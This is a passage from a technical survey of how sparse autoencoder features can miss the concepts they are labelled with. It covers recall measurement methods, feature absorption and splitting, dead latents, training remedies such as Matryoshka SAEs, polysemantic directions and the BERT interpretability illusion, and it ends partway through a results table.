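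When a feature does badly on a test based on labels, it is hard to tell whether the problem is the feature or its label. Some labels are also too vague for recall to be well defined. Huang, Geiger and colleagues give the example of "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a neuron that doesn't activate on a question mark has missed its concept. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contained the phrase "related to", which is just as vague.

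Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, developed a set of four scores that is partly meant to diagnose what is wrong with a label. The one closest to recall is clarity. A language model writes texts from the label, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on them with its activations on random natural text:

$$\text{clarity} = \left|\,2\,P(a_{\text{concept}} > a_{\text{random}}) - 1\,\right|$$

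Here $a_{\text{concept}}$ is the activation on a text written from the label and $a_{\text{random}}$ is the activation on a random text. Clarity is 1 if every text written from the label activates the feature more strongly than every random text, and 0 if the activations distinguish the two kinds of text no better than chance. A clarity of 0.5 normally means that a text written from the label activates the feature more strongly than a random text 75% of the time. Unlike recall, clarity does not depend on a firing threshold.

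Two other scores, responsiveness and purity, measure how well strong activations on natural text match the label. For these, a language model rates passages as clearly containing the concept, partly containing it or not containing it. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which reuses the scores, notes that the calculation discards the partial matches. The passages themselves are also chosen by how strongly they activate the feature. For both reasons, neither score is an estimate of recall on ordinary text. (The fourth score, faithfulness, concerns the feature's effect on what the model writes.)

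Puri and colleagues applied the scores to SAEs for Google's model Gemma 2 2B, using labels from the public website Neuronpedia and labels they generated themselves.

| SAE width | Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 16K | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 65K | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| 65K | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 |

Clarity was well below responsiveness in every case. Many latents had labels that described their activating examples fairly well but were too imprecise for someone to write new text that would activate them. One feature was labelled "belt" but responded to the expression "under someone's belt", so texts about belts in general did not activate it. Better labels raised clarity considerably at both widths, which suggests that many apparent misses are due to faulty labels. It also means that a user who relies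 on published labels will see more misses than the SAE causes.

### Writing text that resembles the activating examples

Tian and colleagues removed the label from the process. For each latent, they collected 15 passages that activated it, including the ten strongest activations they had found, and cut each passage to the activating token plus ten tokens on either side. They showed these to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote ten new texts with the same properties. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it. Adding an automatic label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the labels were sometimes too general.

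Most latents tested in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, which has about a million latents, did well. Of the 1,347 whose labels had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Each latent was tested on only ten texts, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 has about a 3% chance of scoring 0.5 or below, but less than a one in 10,000 chance of scoring 0.2 or below, so chance cannot explain the 23.

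Some generated texts might have failed to activate a latent because they were poor imitations of its activating examples. To check this, the researchers had people compare new texts with those examples without knowing where the new texts came from. The judges rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated. This is good evidence that most of the misses were genuine. A few may still be artefacts, because misses were more common when the relevant words came near the start of a generated text, with little context before them.

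The main weakness is the choice of latents. Some fired on the original passages but not on the shortened versions, so Tian and colleagues dropped any latent that failed on more than 10% of its own shortened passages, to avoid mistaking missing context for poor sensitivity. This removed 51% of the latents in SAEs of width 65K and 79% in those of width 1M. In a separate collection of 112 smaller SAEs, the same step raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98, removing about nine-tenths of the misses. Some of the excluded latents may fire reliably when they have enough context, and others may be unreliable. Latents for concepts that unfold over a long passage, as deception often does, are especially likely to be excluded.

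Among the remaining latents, average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider, from 0.92–0.94 at width 65K to 0.85–0.87 at width 1M. It also fell with width in all seven SAE designs in the smaller collection. At a fixed width, SAEs with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity.

The newest measurements come from Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They start with a text on which a feature is active, paraphrase it, and check whether the feature is still active:

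$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\; P_{x' \sim \mathrm{Para}(x)}\left[A_i(x')=1\right]$$

$A_i(x)=1$ means that feature *i* is active on text *x*, and $x'$ is a paraphrase of *x*. The experiments used TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* highest-scoring latents on each input and set the rest to zero. In a GPT-2 SAE with 12,288 latents and *k* = 128, features that were active at least half the time stayed active on 96% of paraphrases, but rare features stayed active on only 58%. On a larger held-out set of texts, rare features stayed active on 47%. Adding a training objective that rewards features for staying active on paraphrases raised this to 56%.

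To get these numbers, Huang, Jiang and colleagues averaged the model's activations over all the tokens in a text before applying the SAE, whereas an SAE normally reads one token at a time. A feature can also stop firing because the paraphrase removed a word or construction that it legitimately tracks, which is not a miss. However, "rare" here means active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, and the averages leave out anything rarer. Even in the smallest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, the average latent fired on at most about 0.03% of tokens, so the features of most interest for detecting specific concepts would usually fall below this range. Results also vary widely between models, with rare features surviving 65–67% of paraphrases in Gemma 2 9B but 93–99% in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

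### Artificial data with known features

In all these tests, someone has to decide whether a text contains the concept. Artificial data removes the need for that judgment. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated activations by adding up known directions, which makes the linear representation hypothesis true by construction. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features vary in frequency, some tend to occur together, and some can occur only when a more general feature is present, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, matched each latent to the true feature whose direction it most resembled, and counted its hits and misses.

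The best SAE design reached an average F1 of about 0.88, but F1 alone does not determine recall. For a single latent, an F1 of 0.88 could mean 99% precision and 79% recall, or 80% precision and 98% recall. Raising the L0 increased recall and reduced precision. Linear probes trained on the same activations scored much higher, with an average F1 of 0.974 and an average recall of 96.8%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the probes covered only the 4,096 most common features and were trained on labelled examples. Still, their success shows that the SAEs missed information present in the activations.

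These averages also leave out features that have no latent, rather than counting them as misses. There are four times as many features as latents, so at least 12,288 features cannot have a latent of their own. Artificial data may be too simple in other ways. Real concepts may not correspond to single directions, and nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they overlap.

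Another artificial test suggests a problem for the methods that use generated text. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) recorded which latents fired when each feature was present alone, and then combined the features. The combination activated few unexpected latents but failed to activate some of the expected ones. If real SAEs behave this way, tests on short texts written to express one concept will overstate how reliably a latent fires on ordinary text, where many concepts are present at once.

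### Why the estimates differ

Turner, Jermyn and Batson found features that were silent on most relevant text, while Tian and colleagues found average sensitivities of around 0.9. The main reason is that they sampled different things. Imagine a feature labelled "flowers" that fires on 95% of passages about roses and 5% of passages about other flowers, and suppose that roses make up a fifth of all passages about flowers. Its recall for flowers is

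$$0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.23$$

Testing the feature on mentions of flowers in ordinary text would give a recall of about 23%. But the feature's strongest examples would nearly all be about roses, so a language model imitating them would write about roses, and the measured sensitivity would be about 95%. Both figures are correct. The higher one is the recall for a perfectly accurate label, which here would be "roses". If the feature is labelled "flowers", a reader needs the lower one to judge what it means when the feature is inactive.

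The choice of features probably widened the gap. Turner, Jermyn and Batson examined three features with broad labels, too few to represent a dictionary, and Tian and colleagues excluded most of the latents in their widest SAEs. So neither result is a good estimate of a typical latent's recall under its published label. As far as these studies show, that recall could be anywhere from very low to above 90%, depending on the feature and how closely its label fits.

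The table compares the sources of test cases.

| Source of cases | What silence on a case can mean | Likely error in the estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| A program's rule | A miss, or a rule that is too broad | Small if the rule is exact |
| Ordinary text, filtered by a language model | A miss, a label that is too broad, or a mistake by the judge | Too low if the judge accepts irrelevant text |
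| Text written from the label | A miss, or a label that is too broad | Too high if the language model writes only typical cases |
| Text that imitates activating examples | A miss, or a poor imitation | Too high for any concept broader than the examples |
| Artificial data | A miss | Unknown for real models |

The choice of cases may also explain a disagreement about L0. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity rises with L0, as recall does in SynthSAEBench. But when Huang, Jiang and colleagues raised *k* from 32 to 128, the average sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.645 to 0.497. Width made almost no difference in their experiment, although it mattered in Tian and colleagues' results.

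The paraphrase test starts from every text on which a feature is active, and a larger *k* includes weaker activations, which are the easiest to lose. Features closest to the cutoff disappeared after 94% of paraphrases, and those furthest from it after fewer than 1%. Suppose a feature is active on 20 out of 100 relevant texts when *k* is 32, and remains active after 13 of those 20 are paraphrased. With a larger *k*, it might be active on 40 texts and remain active after 20 of them are paraphrased. Its score on the paraphrase test would drop from 65% to 50%, even though its recall on the original texts had doubled. If the encoder stays the same, raising *k* can only add to the latents selected on each input, so it cannot reduce recall on a fixed set of cases. But Huang, Jiang and colleagues retrained the SAE for each value of *k*, which changed the encoder, so some of the decline could be a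 real loss of recall. Testing this would require running all the SAEs on the same labelled cases, chosen without reference to any of their activations.

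## Why a feature stays silent when the concept is present

Recall shows how often a feature misses its concept, but not what happened to the information on the inputs it missed. A linear probe can help to find out. An SAE splits each activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, which the active latents produce, and an error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. If a probe with weights $\mathbf{w}$ detects the concept in $\mathbf{x}$, its score (apart from the constant offset) divides between the two parts:

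$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}$$

When the labelled latent is silent and most of the score comes from the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, other latents are carrying the information. The SAE has failed to encode the information if most of the score comes from the reconstruction error $\mathbf{e}$ instead.

### Absorption

Many specific concepts imply a general one. The token "short" always starts with S, and text about algebra is always about mathematics. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that SAEs trained on such pairs tend to learn a latent for the general concept (the parent) that does not activate when the specific concept (the child) is present. The child's latent includes the parent's direction as well as its own, so the paper calls this effect absorption.

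The sparsity penalty causes it. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the parent's direction ("starts with S") and $\mathbf{c}$ the child's ("short"), each of length 1 and perpendicular to the other. The activation on "short" is then $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$, and an SAE can reconstruct it perfectly in two ways:

- Separate latents for $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ each have an activation of 1, so the penalty is 2.
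- A single merged latent with the unit-length decoder vector $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$ has an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about 1.41.

On other words that start with S, the parent latent fires alone and adds 1 to the penalty with or without merging. Merging therefore lowers the loss without harming the reconstruction. (In Chanin and colleagues' proof, the decoder vector can grow longer without adding to the penalty, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1.) *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that merging has this advantage for any positive strengths *a* and *b* of the two concepts, because $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ is less than $a+b$. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but they allow only *k* active latents per input, and merging frees one of the *k* for something else.

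The parent latent has to stay silent on "short", or it would add $\mathbf{p}$ a second time. An encoder direction of $\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{c}$ achieves this:

$$(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{c})\cdot\mathbf{p} = 1 \qquad\qquad (\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{c})\cdot(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The parent latent's decoder vector is still exactly $\mathbf{p}$. Anyone who inspected that vector, or read the examples that activate the latent most strongly, would conclude that the latent represents "starts with S".

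Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four artificial concepts, represented by mutually perpendicular directions. One concept was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the 5% concepts occur only together with the 25% concept. The latent for the 25% concept no longer fired on any input that contained both, so its precision was perfect but its recall was only 80%.

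Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied slightly from input to input, its latent had an activation of 1.00 on the parent alone but only 0.22 when the child was also present. With both present, the latent did not activate at all if the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. A researcher who counts only strong activations would record even more misses. Absorption can also occur when the child sometimes appears without the parent. When 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the parent latent still weakened to 0.67 on inputs containing both.

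### The "starts with S" latent

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using the first letters of words, because the right answer is always clear. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with several words and their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the new word and picked the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. None of the SAEs, which came from Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection, matched the probes' F1.

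In one SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" feature and has an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most words that start with S but is silent on "short", which the probe classifies correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on other S words, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream as latent 6510 does on those words.

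Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses this contribution by setting each active latent to zero in turn. They measured the change in the model's logit for S (its raw score for that answer) relative to the average logit of the other letters. Removing latent 1085 changed this relative score by more than 6, while removing any other active latent changed it by well under 0.5.

This result could also be explained if latent 1085 only encoded which word is present and later layers computed the first letter from that. To test this, the researchers projected the probe direction out of latent 1085's decoder vector and repeated the ablation, so that it removed everything the latent contributed except its "starts with S" component. The large effect disappeared. The model was therefore relying on the letter component of latent 1085, and latent 6510 was silent even though the model represented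 and used the first letter.

### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues turned this case study into a measurement. For each letter, they first find the latents that jointly act as its main detector. They then collect the tokens on which all of these latents are silent but the probe is correct, taking a random 200 if there are more, and estimate the effect of ablating each latent. A token counts as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect

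- has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and
- has an effect at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.

The absorption rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorption cases}}{\text{number of tokens the probe correctly identifies}}$$

The thresholds are judgement calls, but the researchers report that any similarity threshold from just above 0 to 0.05, and any gap threshold from 0.5 to 3.0, should work about as well.

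Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including ones trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider SAEs and in SAEs with a lower L0. A wider dictionary has room for more latents that respond to single words, each of which can absorb a letter, and a lower L0 puts more pressure on the SAE to fire one latent instead of two. Accordingly, letter latents had high precision and low recall in low-L0 SAEs, and the reverse in high-L0 SAEs.

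These rates are probably too low, because the method counts a case only if the main latents are completely silent and a single other latent dominates, so it misses partial absorption and absorption shared among several latents. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model answers, so ablating latents at the original word has little effect. Chanin and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the probe's score each active latent contributes, instead of ablating latents. This would work at any layer, but it would no longer show that the model uses the information.

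In a 65,536-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Jin and colleagues found an absorption rate of 0.19. By the formula above, this limits the letter latents' recall to about 81% of the tokens the probe gets right, so silence lowers the odds that the concept is present to no less than 0.19 times their previous value. That average is misleading for individual words. A "starts with S" latent that never fires on "short" has a recall of zero on that word, so its silence there is no evidence that the concept is absent.

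The same test works for other concepts if a researcher can train a probe and find a task on which the model uses the concept. But it is much harder to guess which specific latents might have absorbed a concept like deception.

### Splitting

An SAE can also divide a concept among several latents that each cover some of the cases. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation" feature that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving no latent for punctuation in general. Chanin and colleagues found that one Gemma Scope SAE had separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L".

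The usual loss does not prevent a general latent from being split into more specific ones, because it is calculated for each input separately and then summed. One latent that fires on all words starting with L gives the same loss as two latents that each fire on a different half of them. If the two latents also encode the case of the letter, they give a lower loss than firing one latent for the letter and another for the case.

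Splitting is less troublesome than absorption, because the pieces are few and easy to recognise. Researchers can detect it with a *k*-sparse probe, a linear probe that can use only *k* latents, chosen for how well they jointly predict the concept. Chanin and colleagues treat a rise in F1 of more than 0.03 from an added latent as a sign of splitting. For the letter L, a second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For N, which had not split, F1 stayed roughly constant as they added latents.

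### Signals below the threshold

Sometimes the latent responds to the concept, but too weakly to fire. Suppose a concept has strength *a* along a latent's unit-length decoder vector and nothing else is present. The activation *f* that minimises the loss is then

$$\min_{f \ge 0}\; (a-f)^2 + \lambda f \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = \max\left(0,\; a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

Any concept weaker than $\lambda/2$ therefore gets an activation of exactly zero. In practice the cutoff may need to be higher, because the encoder must also filter out interference from other directions. *SynthSAEBench* found that F1 fell in every type of SAE when the strengths of its artificial features varied more, because weak occurrences were hard to distinguish from interference. JumpReLU SAEs instead learn a separate threshold for each latent, and a TopK SAE sets a latent to zero, even if its value is positive, when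 *k* others are stronger.

A researcher can test whether the threshold is hiding a latent's response by reading the latent's value before the cutoff. If that value is consistently higher on texts that contain the concept than on other texts, the latent is sensitive to the concept and the threshold is hiding its response. For a TopK SAE, one can also run the same encoder with a larger *k* and see whether the latent becomes active. In absorption, the probe's score is high, but the parent latent's value is low even before the cutoff, and another latent supplies the missing direction.

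### Concepts without a latent

A dictionary has a limited number of latents, and a rare concept may not get one. A latent that would fire on a fraction *q* of tokens and reduce the loss by *g* each time would reduce the average loss by *qg*. A latent for a concept found in one token per million must therefore reduce the loss a thousand times as much per use to have the same effect on the average as a latent for a concept found in one token per thousand. This is why an SAE can have separate latents for "l" and "L" but none for a rare concept that people care about much more. Researchers sometimes use the term "dark matter" for concepts that a model represents but its SAEs have no latents for, such as the London boroughs missing from Claude 3 Sonnet's SAE.

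A shortage of latents can also affect concepts that do have a latent. According to *SynthSAEBench*, an SAE with fewer latents than there are true features can lower its reconstruction error by mixing several features into one latent, especially if they tend to occur together.

An SAE may also drop a distinction because it is too small to be worth encoding. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyse families of concepts such as fruits, in which each child's direction is the shared parent direction plus a perpendicular part of length $\alpha$. If *k* children are present at once and each active latent costs $\lambda$, separate child latents cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error. A single parent latent costs $\lambda$ but leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent latent alone is cheaper when

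$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With two children present and $\alpha$ = 0.5, this happens once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, but here the specific concepts lose their latents and the general one keeps its own, which is the opposite of what Chanin and colleagues found. In artificial data, trained TopK SAEs switched from child latents to a parent latent about where the formula predicts in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept a parent latent alongside some child latents, so comparing the two pure strategies only roughly predicts what an SAE will learn.

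The SAE's training data can cause the same problem even when the dictionary is large enough. Jin and colleagues trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text. A concept that occurs once in every 10 million tokens would appear only about 50 times in that sample, and a concept specific to conversations with a chatbot might not appear at all. The model could still represent both well, because it learned from far more text, and often from other kinds of text.

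Retraining the SAE can show whether the dictionary was too small or the data had too few examples of the concept. A researcher can widen the SAE and keep the data the same, or keep the width and add examples, then check which change produces a latent for the concept. SAEs trained with different random seeds can also learn different latents, so the researcher should repeat both comparisons with several seeds.

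### Dead latents

A dead latent never fires, so nobody labels it, and it is unlikely to be the silent feature that a researcher is watching. Dead latents do harm indirectly, by leaving a dictionary with fewer working latents than its size suggests, so more concepts have no latent.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated why the same SAE design left almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. In some models, a few dimensions of the activation take large values that barely change from one input to the next. Before training, the input to latent *i* has a constant part and a part that varies:

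$$z_i = \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

If the average activation $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is large, a latent whose encoder vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ points away from $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ has a negative pre-activation on every input. The latent never fires, so it receives no gradient to learn from.

Simon and colleagues measure the problem by $\gamma$, the length of $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. The expected proportion of latents that start out dead in this way is

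$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and *C* is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 activations. This gives almost none at $\gamma$ = 1, about 20% at $\gamma$ = 5 and about 39% at $\gamma$ = 15. The competition in TopK SAEs kills many more. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with this kind of death and 0.89 with death from competition.

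Subtracting the average activation before training removes the constant part. This cut the proportion of latents that were dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to almost zero on the protein model ESM3. Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead latents on every language model they tried. The 65% of latents that were dead in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet may therefore have had another cause, such as the SAE's very large number of latents.

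The number of latents that look dead depends on the size of the text sample, because a working latent for a concept that appears once per 100 million tokens will usually not fire in a sample of 10 million.

### Concepts that are not single directions

A standard SAE latent fires when the activation lies on one side of a flat boundary. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, point out that this only suits concepts that such a boundary can separate from everything else. For example, if a model encodes temperature as a position along a line, with "cold" below 1, "lukewarm" between 1 and 2, and "hot" above 2, no single latent along this line can pick out "lukewarm". A latent that fires above 1 also fires on "hot", and raising its threshold to 2 removes "lukewarm" and keeps "hot".

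A concept can also need several dimensions. A TopK SAE uses the same number of latents for every input, so it poorly reconstructs concepts with more than *k* dimensions. In artificial data made of clusters, Hindupur and colleagues found that ReLU and JumpReLU latents had low F1 on a cluster that no flat boundary could separate, and that TopK SAEs had high error on clusters with too many dimensions. Their alternative, SpaDE, activates latents according to how close the activation is to a set of learned points, and lets the number of active latents vary. It did well on both kinds of data. They also tested it on a small language model trained on formal languages and on an image model, but results at this scale are weak evidence of how well it would work on a large language model.

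The probe test from the start of this section fails for such concepts, because a linear probe has a flat boundary too. If a nonlinear classifier succeeds where a linear probe fails, that is evidence that the concept's shape is the problem. But a flexible classifier might compute the concept from simpler information. Training the same classifier on a much earlier layer or on an untrained copy of the model helps check for this. If it does equally well there, its success on the original layer is not evidence that the model represents the concept in this shape.

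### Information left in the reconstruction error

Weak signals, concepts without a latent and concepts with awkward shapes can all end up in the reconstruction error $\mathbf{e}$. If the probe's score comes mostly from $\mathbf{e}$, searching the active latents for the concept is unlikely to work. A larger dictionary may not fully solve this, because Engels and others, cited by Chanin and colleagues, found that some of the error does not break down into linear parts.

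A researcher can test whether the model uses information in the error by running it with $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ in place of $\mathbf{x}$. If the model then fails at a task that depends on the concept, the error probably contained something it needed. Replacing the activation can also disrupt the model in other ways, so a control task that does not involve the concept is useful. Experiments on single latents usually add the error back to keep the model's output unchanged, as Chanin and colleagues did. The model can then use a concept even though every latent related to it is silent.

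### Training SAEs to miss less

Most work on reducing misses has focused on absorption. A simple remedy suggested by the toy models is to make the encoder and decoder share weights. The parent latent then has the encoder direction $\mathbf{p}$ and also fires on the child, because $\mathbf{p}\cdot(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}) = 1$. This removes absorption in the four-concept toy model and in one with ten concepts in nine dimensions, although the second model's reconstruction is no longer perfect. Real SAEs are very different from toy models, and tied weights might raise their reconstruction error considerably, so these results are best seen as support for the explanation of absorption.

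Matryoshka SAEs have been more successful in practice. They arrange their latents in nested groups, and the loss requires each group to reconstruct the activation without help from latents outside it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m}\left(\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\rVert_2^2 + \lambda S_m\right)$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty. The smallest group has little room for a latent devoted to the word "short". Its "starts with S" latent therefore has to fire on "short", or the group will reconstruct that word badly.

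Jin and colleagues' C2R takes a different approach and adds a penalty that looks across a whole batch of inputs. For two latents with similar decoder vectors, it adds up the length of each latent's list of activations:

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i z_{1,i}^2} + \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i z_{2,i}^2}$$

The toy model shows why this helps. Out of 100 inputs, 25 contain the parent and 5 of those also contain the child. The ordinary penalty is lower for absorption (about 27.1) than for separate latents (30), but the batch penalty is higher for absorption ($\sqrt{20}+\sqrt{10} \approx 7.63$) than for separate latents ($\sqrt{25}+\sqrt{5} \approx 7.24$). The argument depends on the parent being common enough relative to the child, which was true of 88.1% of the absorption pairs that Jin and colleagues checked.

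They compared these methods and OrtSAE, which discourages latents from having similar decoder vectors, on Gemma 2 2B. Each figure is an average over five training runs of an SAE with 65,536 latents. The output score is 1 if replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged, and 0 if it changes them as much as setting the activations to zero does.

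| SAE | Absorption rate | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK (baseline) | 0.191 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.962 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.960 |

Jin and colleagues prefer C2R because it does not reduce the output score. For someone who wants to treat an inactive feature as evidence that a concept is absent, the Matryoshka SAE looks like the better choice here, since it cuts absorption by about four-fifths with very little loss in reconstruction. The difference between OrtSAE and C2R is within the variation between training runs.

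Researchers can also reduce absorption by changing the training text. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that disrupting the patterns of which words occur together consistently reduced absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B.

Reducing absorption does not remove every miss. In *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs came closer to linear probes than any other SAE design, but still fell well short of them. Tian and colleagues found that the average sensitivity of Matryoshka SAEs falls as they get wider, as it does for other designs, even though Matryoshka SAEs are meant to cope better with scale. One possible reason is that nesting protects a parent only if its group excludes the child. In Jin and colleagues' version, half of the 65,536 latents lie outside all the smaller groups, so a parent and child that are both in that half can still merge.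 First letters are common concepts and probably belong to the smallest group, so a low absorption rate on letters may overstate how well the method protects rarer concepts. Some of the loss in sensitivity could also come from weak signals, which nesting does not address.

### When a group of latents recovers the misses

If the information is in the reconstruction, a researcher can try to recover it by counting the concept as present whenever any of several latents fires. This works well for splitting. The latents for "l" and "L" together detect nearly everything that a single "starts with L" latent would, and neither adds many false positives.

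Absorption is harder to repair in this way. Latent 1085 is a good addition to a "starts with S" group because everything it responds to starts with S, but it recovers only variants of one word. If the main latent has a recall of 80% and each absorbing latent covers another 0.5% of cases, raising recall to 90% takes 20 of them. This also explains why a *k*-sparse probe barely improves after it has found the main pieces of a concept.

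A group of latents helps with weak signals only if another latent in the group fires on them, and it cannot recover information that is entirely in the reconstruction error. If the concept has no latent of its own, a combination of broader latents may still identify it, but the rule must require several of them to fire together, because accepting any one of them would produce many false positives.

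A researcher needs labelled examples to choose the group, and could use the same examples to train an ordinary probe on the full activations. The probe will usually have better recall, but each latent in the group has its own label and examples, so a person can see what kind of case triggered it. The group covers only the kinds of case that were in the labelled examples. Suppose a "deception" latent doesn't fire on lies about medical records because a more specific latent has absorbed them. If none of the labelled examples involved medical records, the group will probably miss those lies too.

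## Features with several meanings, and labels that change with the dataset

A feature with low recall may still have a label that accurately describes the inputs on which it fires, but sometimes the label is wrong about those inputs too. The feature may respond to several unrelated concepts, or to one thing in the text used for labelling and something else in other text.

If a feature fires reliably on both song titles and dates, its inactivity is good evidence that no song title is present. The second meaning does not by itself weaken this evidence, which depends on recall, or how often the feature fires when a song title is present. But the overlap that gives a feature extra meanings can also push it below its threshold when its main concept is present. And if a feature's label comes from one corpus, the feature may not track that concept in another, so its inactivity there is very weak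 evidence that the concept is absent.

### Polysemantic neurons and interference

Any layer in superposition has polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts. Each concept's direction is a list of numbers, one per neuron, so if there are more directions than neurons, some neurons must have nonzero entries in several lists.

SAE latents are supposed to avoid this by giving each concept its own unit, but the directions still overlap. If every direction has length 1, reading the activation $\mathbf{x}$ along the direction of concept *i* gives

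$$\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} = a_i + \sum_{j\neq i} a_j\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)$$

The sum is the interference from other concepts, and it can be positive or negative. Suppose a feature fires when its reading is above 0.5. If its concept is absent but two others are present at strength 1, each with a cosine of 0.3 to the feature's direction, the reading is 0.6 and the feature fires. If its concept is present at strength 1 along with two others whose cosines are −0.3, the reading is 0.4 and the feature does not fire.

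The artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* packs 3,200 random directions into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once at strengths near 1. The cosine between two random directions in 100 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.1, so the interference from 20 of them is typically about $\sqrt{20}\times 0.1$, or a little under 0.5. In the simpler version of the data, each concept is present in 0.625% of inputs. The table assumes a concept of strength 1 and normally distributed interference with a standard deviation of 0.5.

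| Threshold for firing | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 3% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 43% |
| 2.0 | 2% | 82% |

A trained encoder should do better, because it can tilt each latent's encoder direction away from common sources of interference. Still, the table shows that a feature's strongest examples can seem to match a concept even when most of its firings are unrelated to it.

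### The BERT illusion

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known demonstration that a label can depend on the corpus. The researchers studied BERT, an older Google language model, using four corpora: 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 sentences from Wikipedia generally, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces for a special token that represents the whole sentence. They treated each position as a neuron and looked at the ten sentences in each corpus that activated it most strongly.

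On Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about what particular songs mean. In the question-answering dataset, they described events on a given date, such as a wartime air battle or a band signing a contract. In the novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Anyone who had seen only one corpus would have labeled the neuron confidently, but the three labels would have had nothing in common.

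To check that they weren't imagining these patterns, the researchers had two annotators judge each set of ten sentences. A set contained either the top-activating sentences for a neuron, those for a random direction in the same space, or random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number judged | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
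|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
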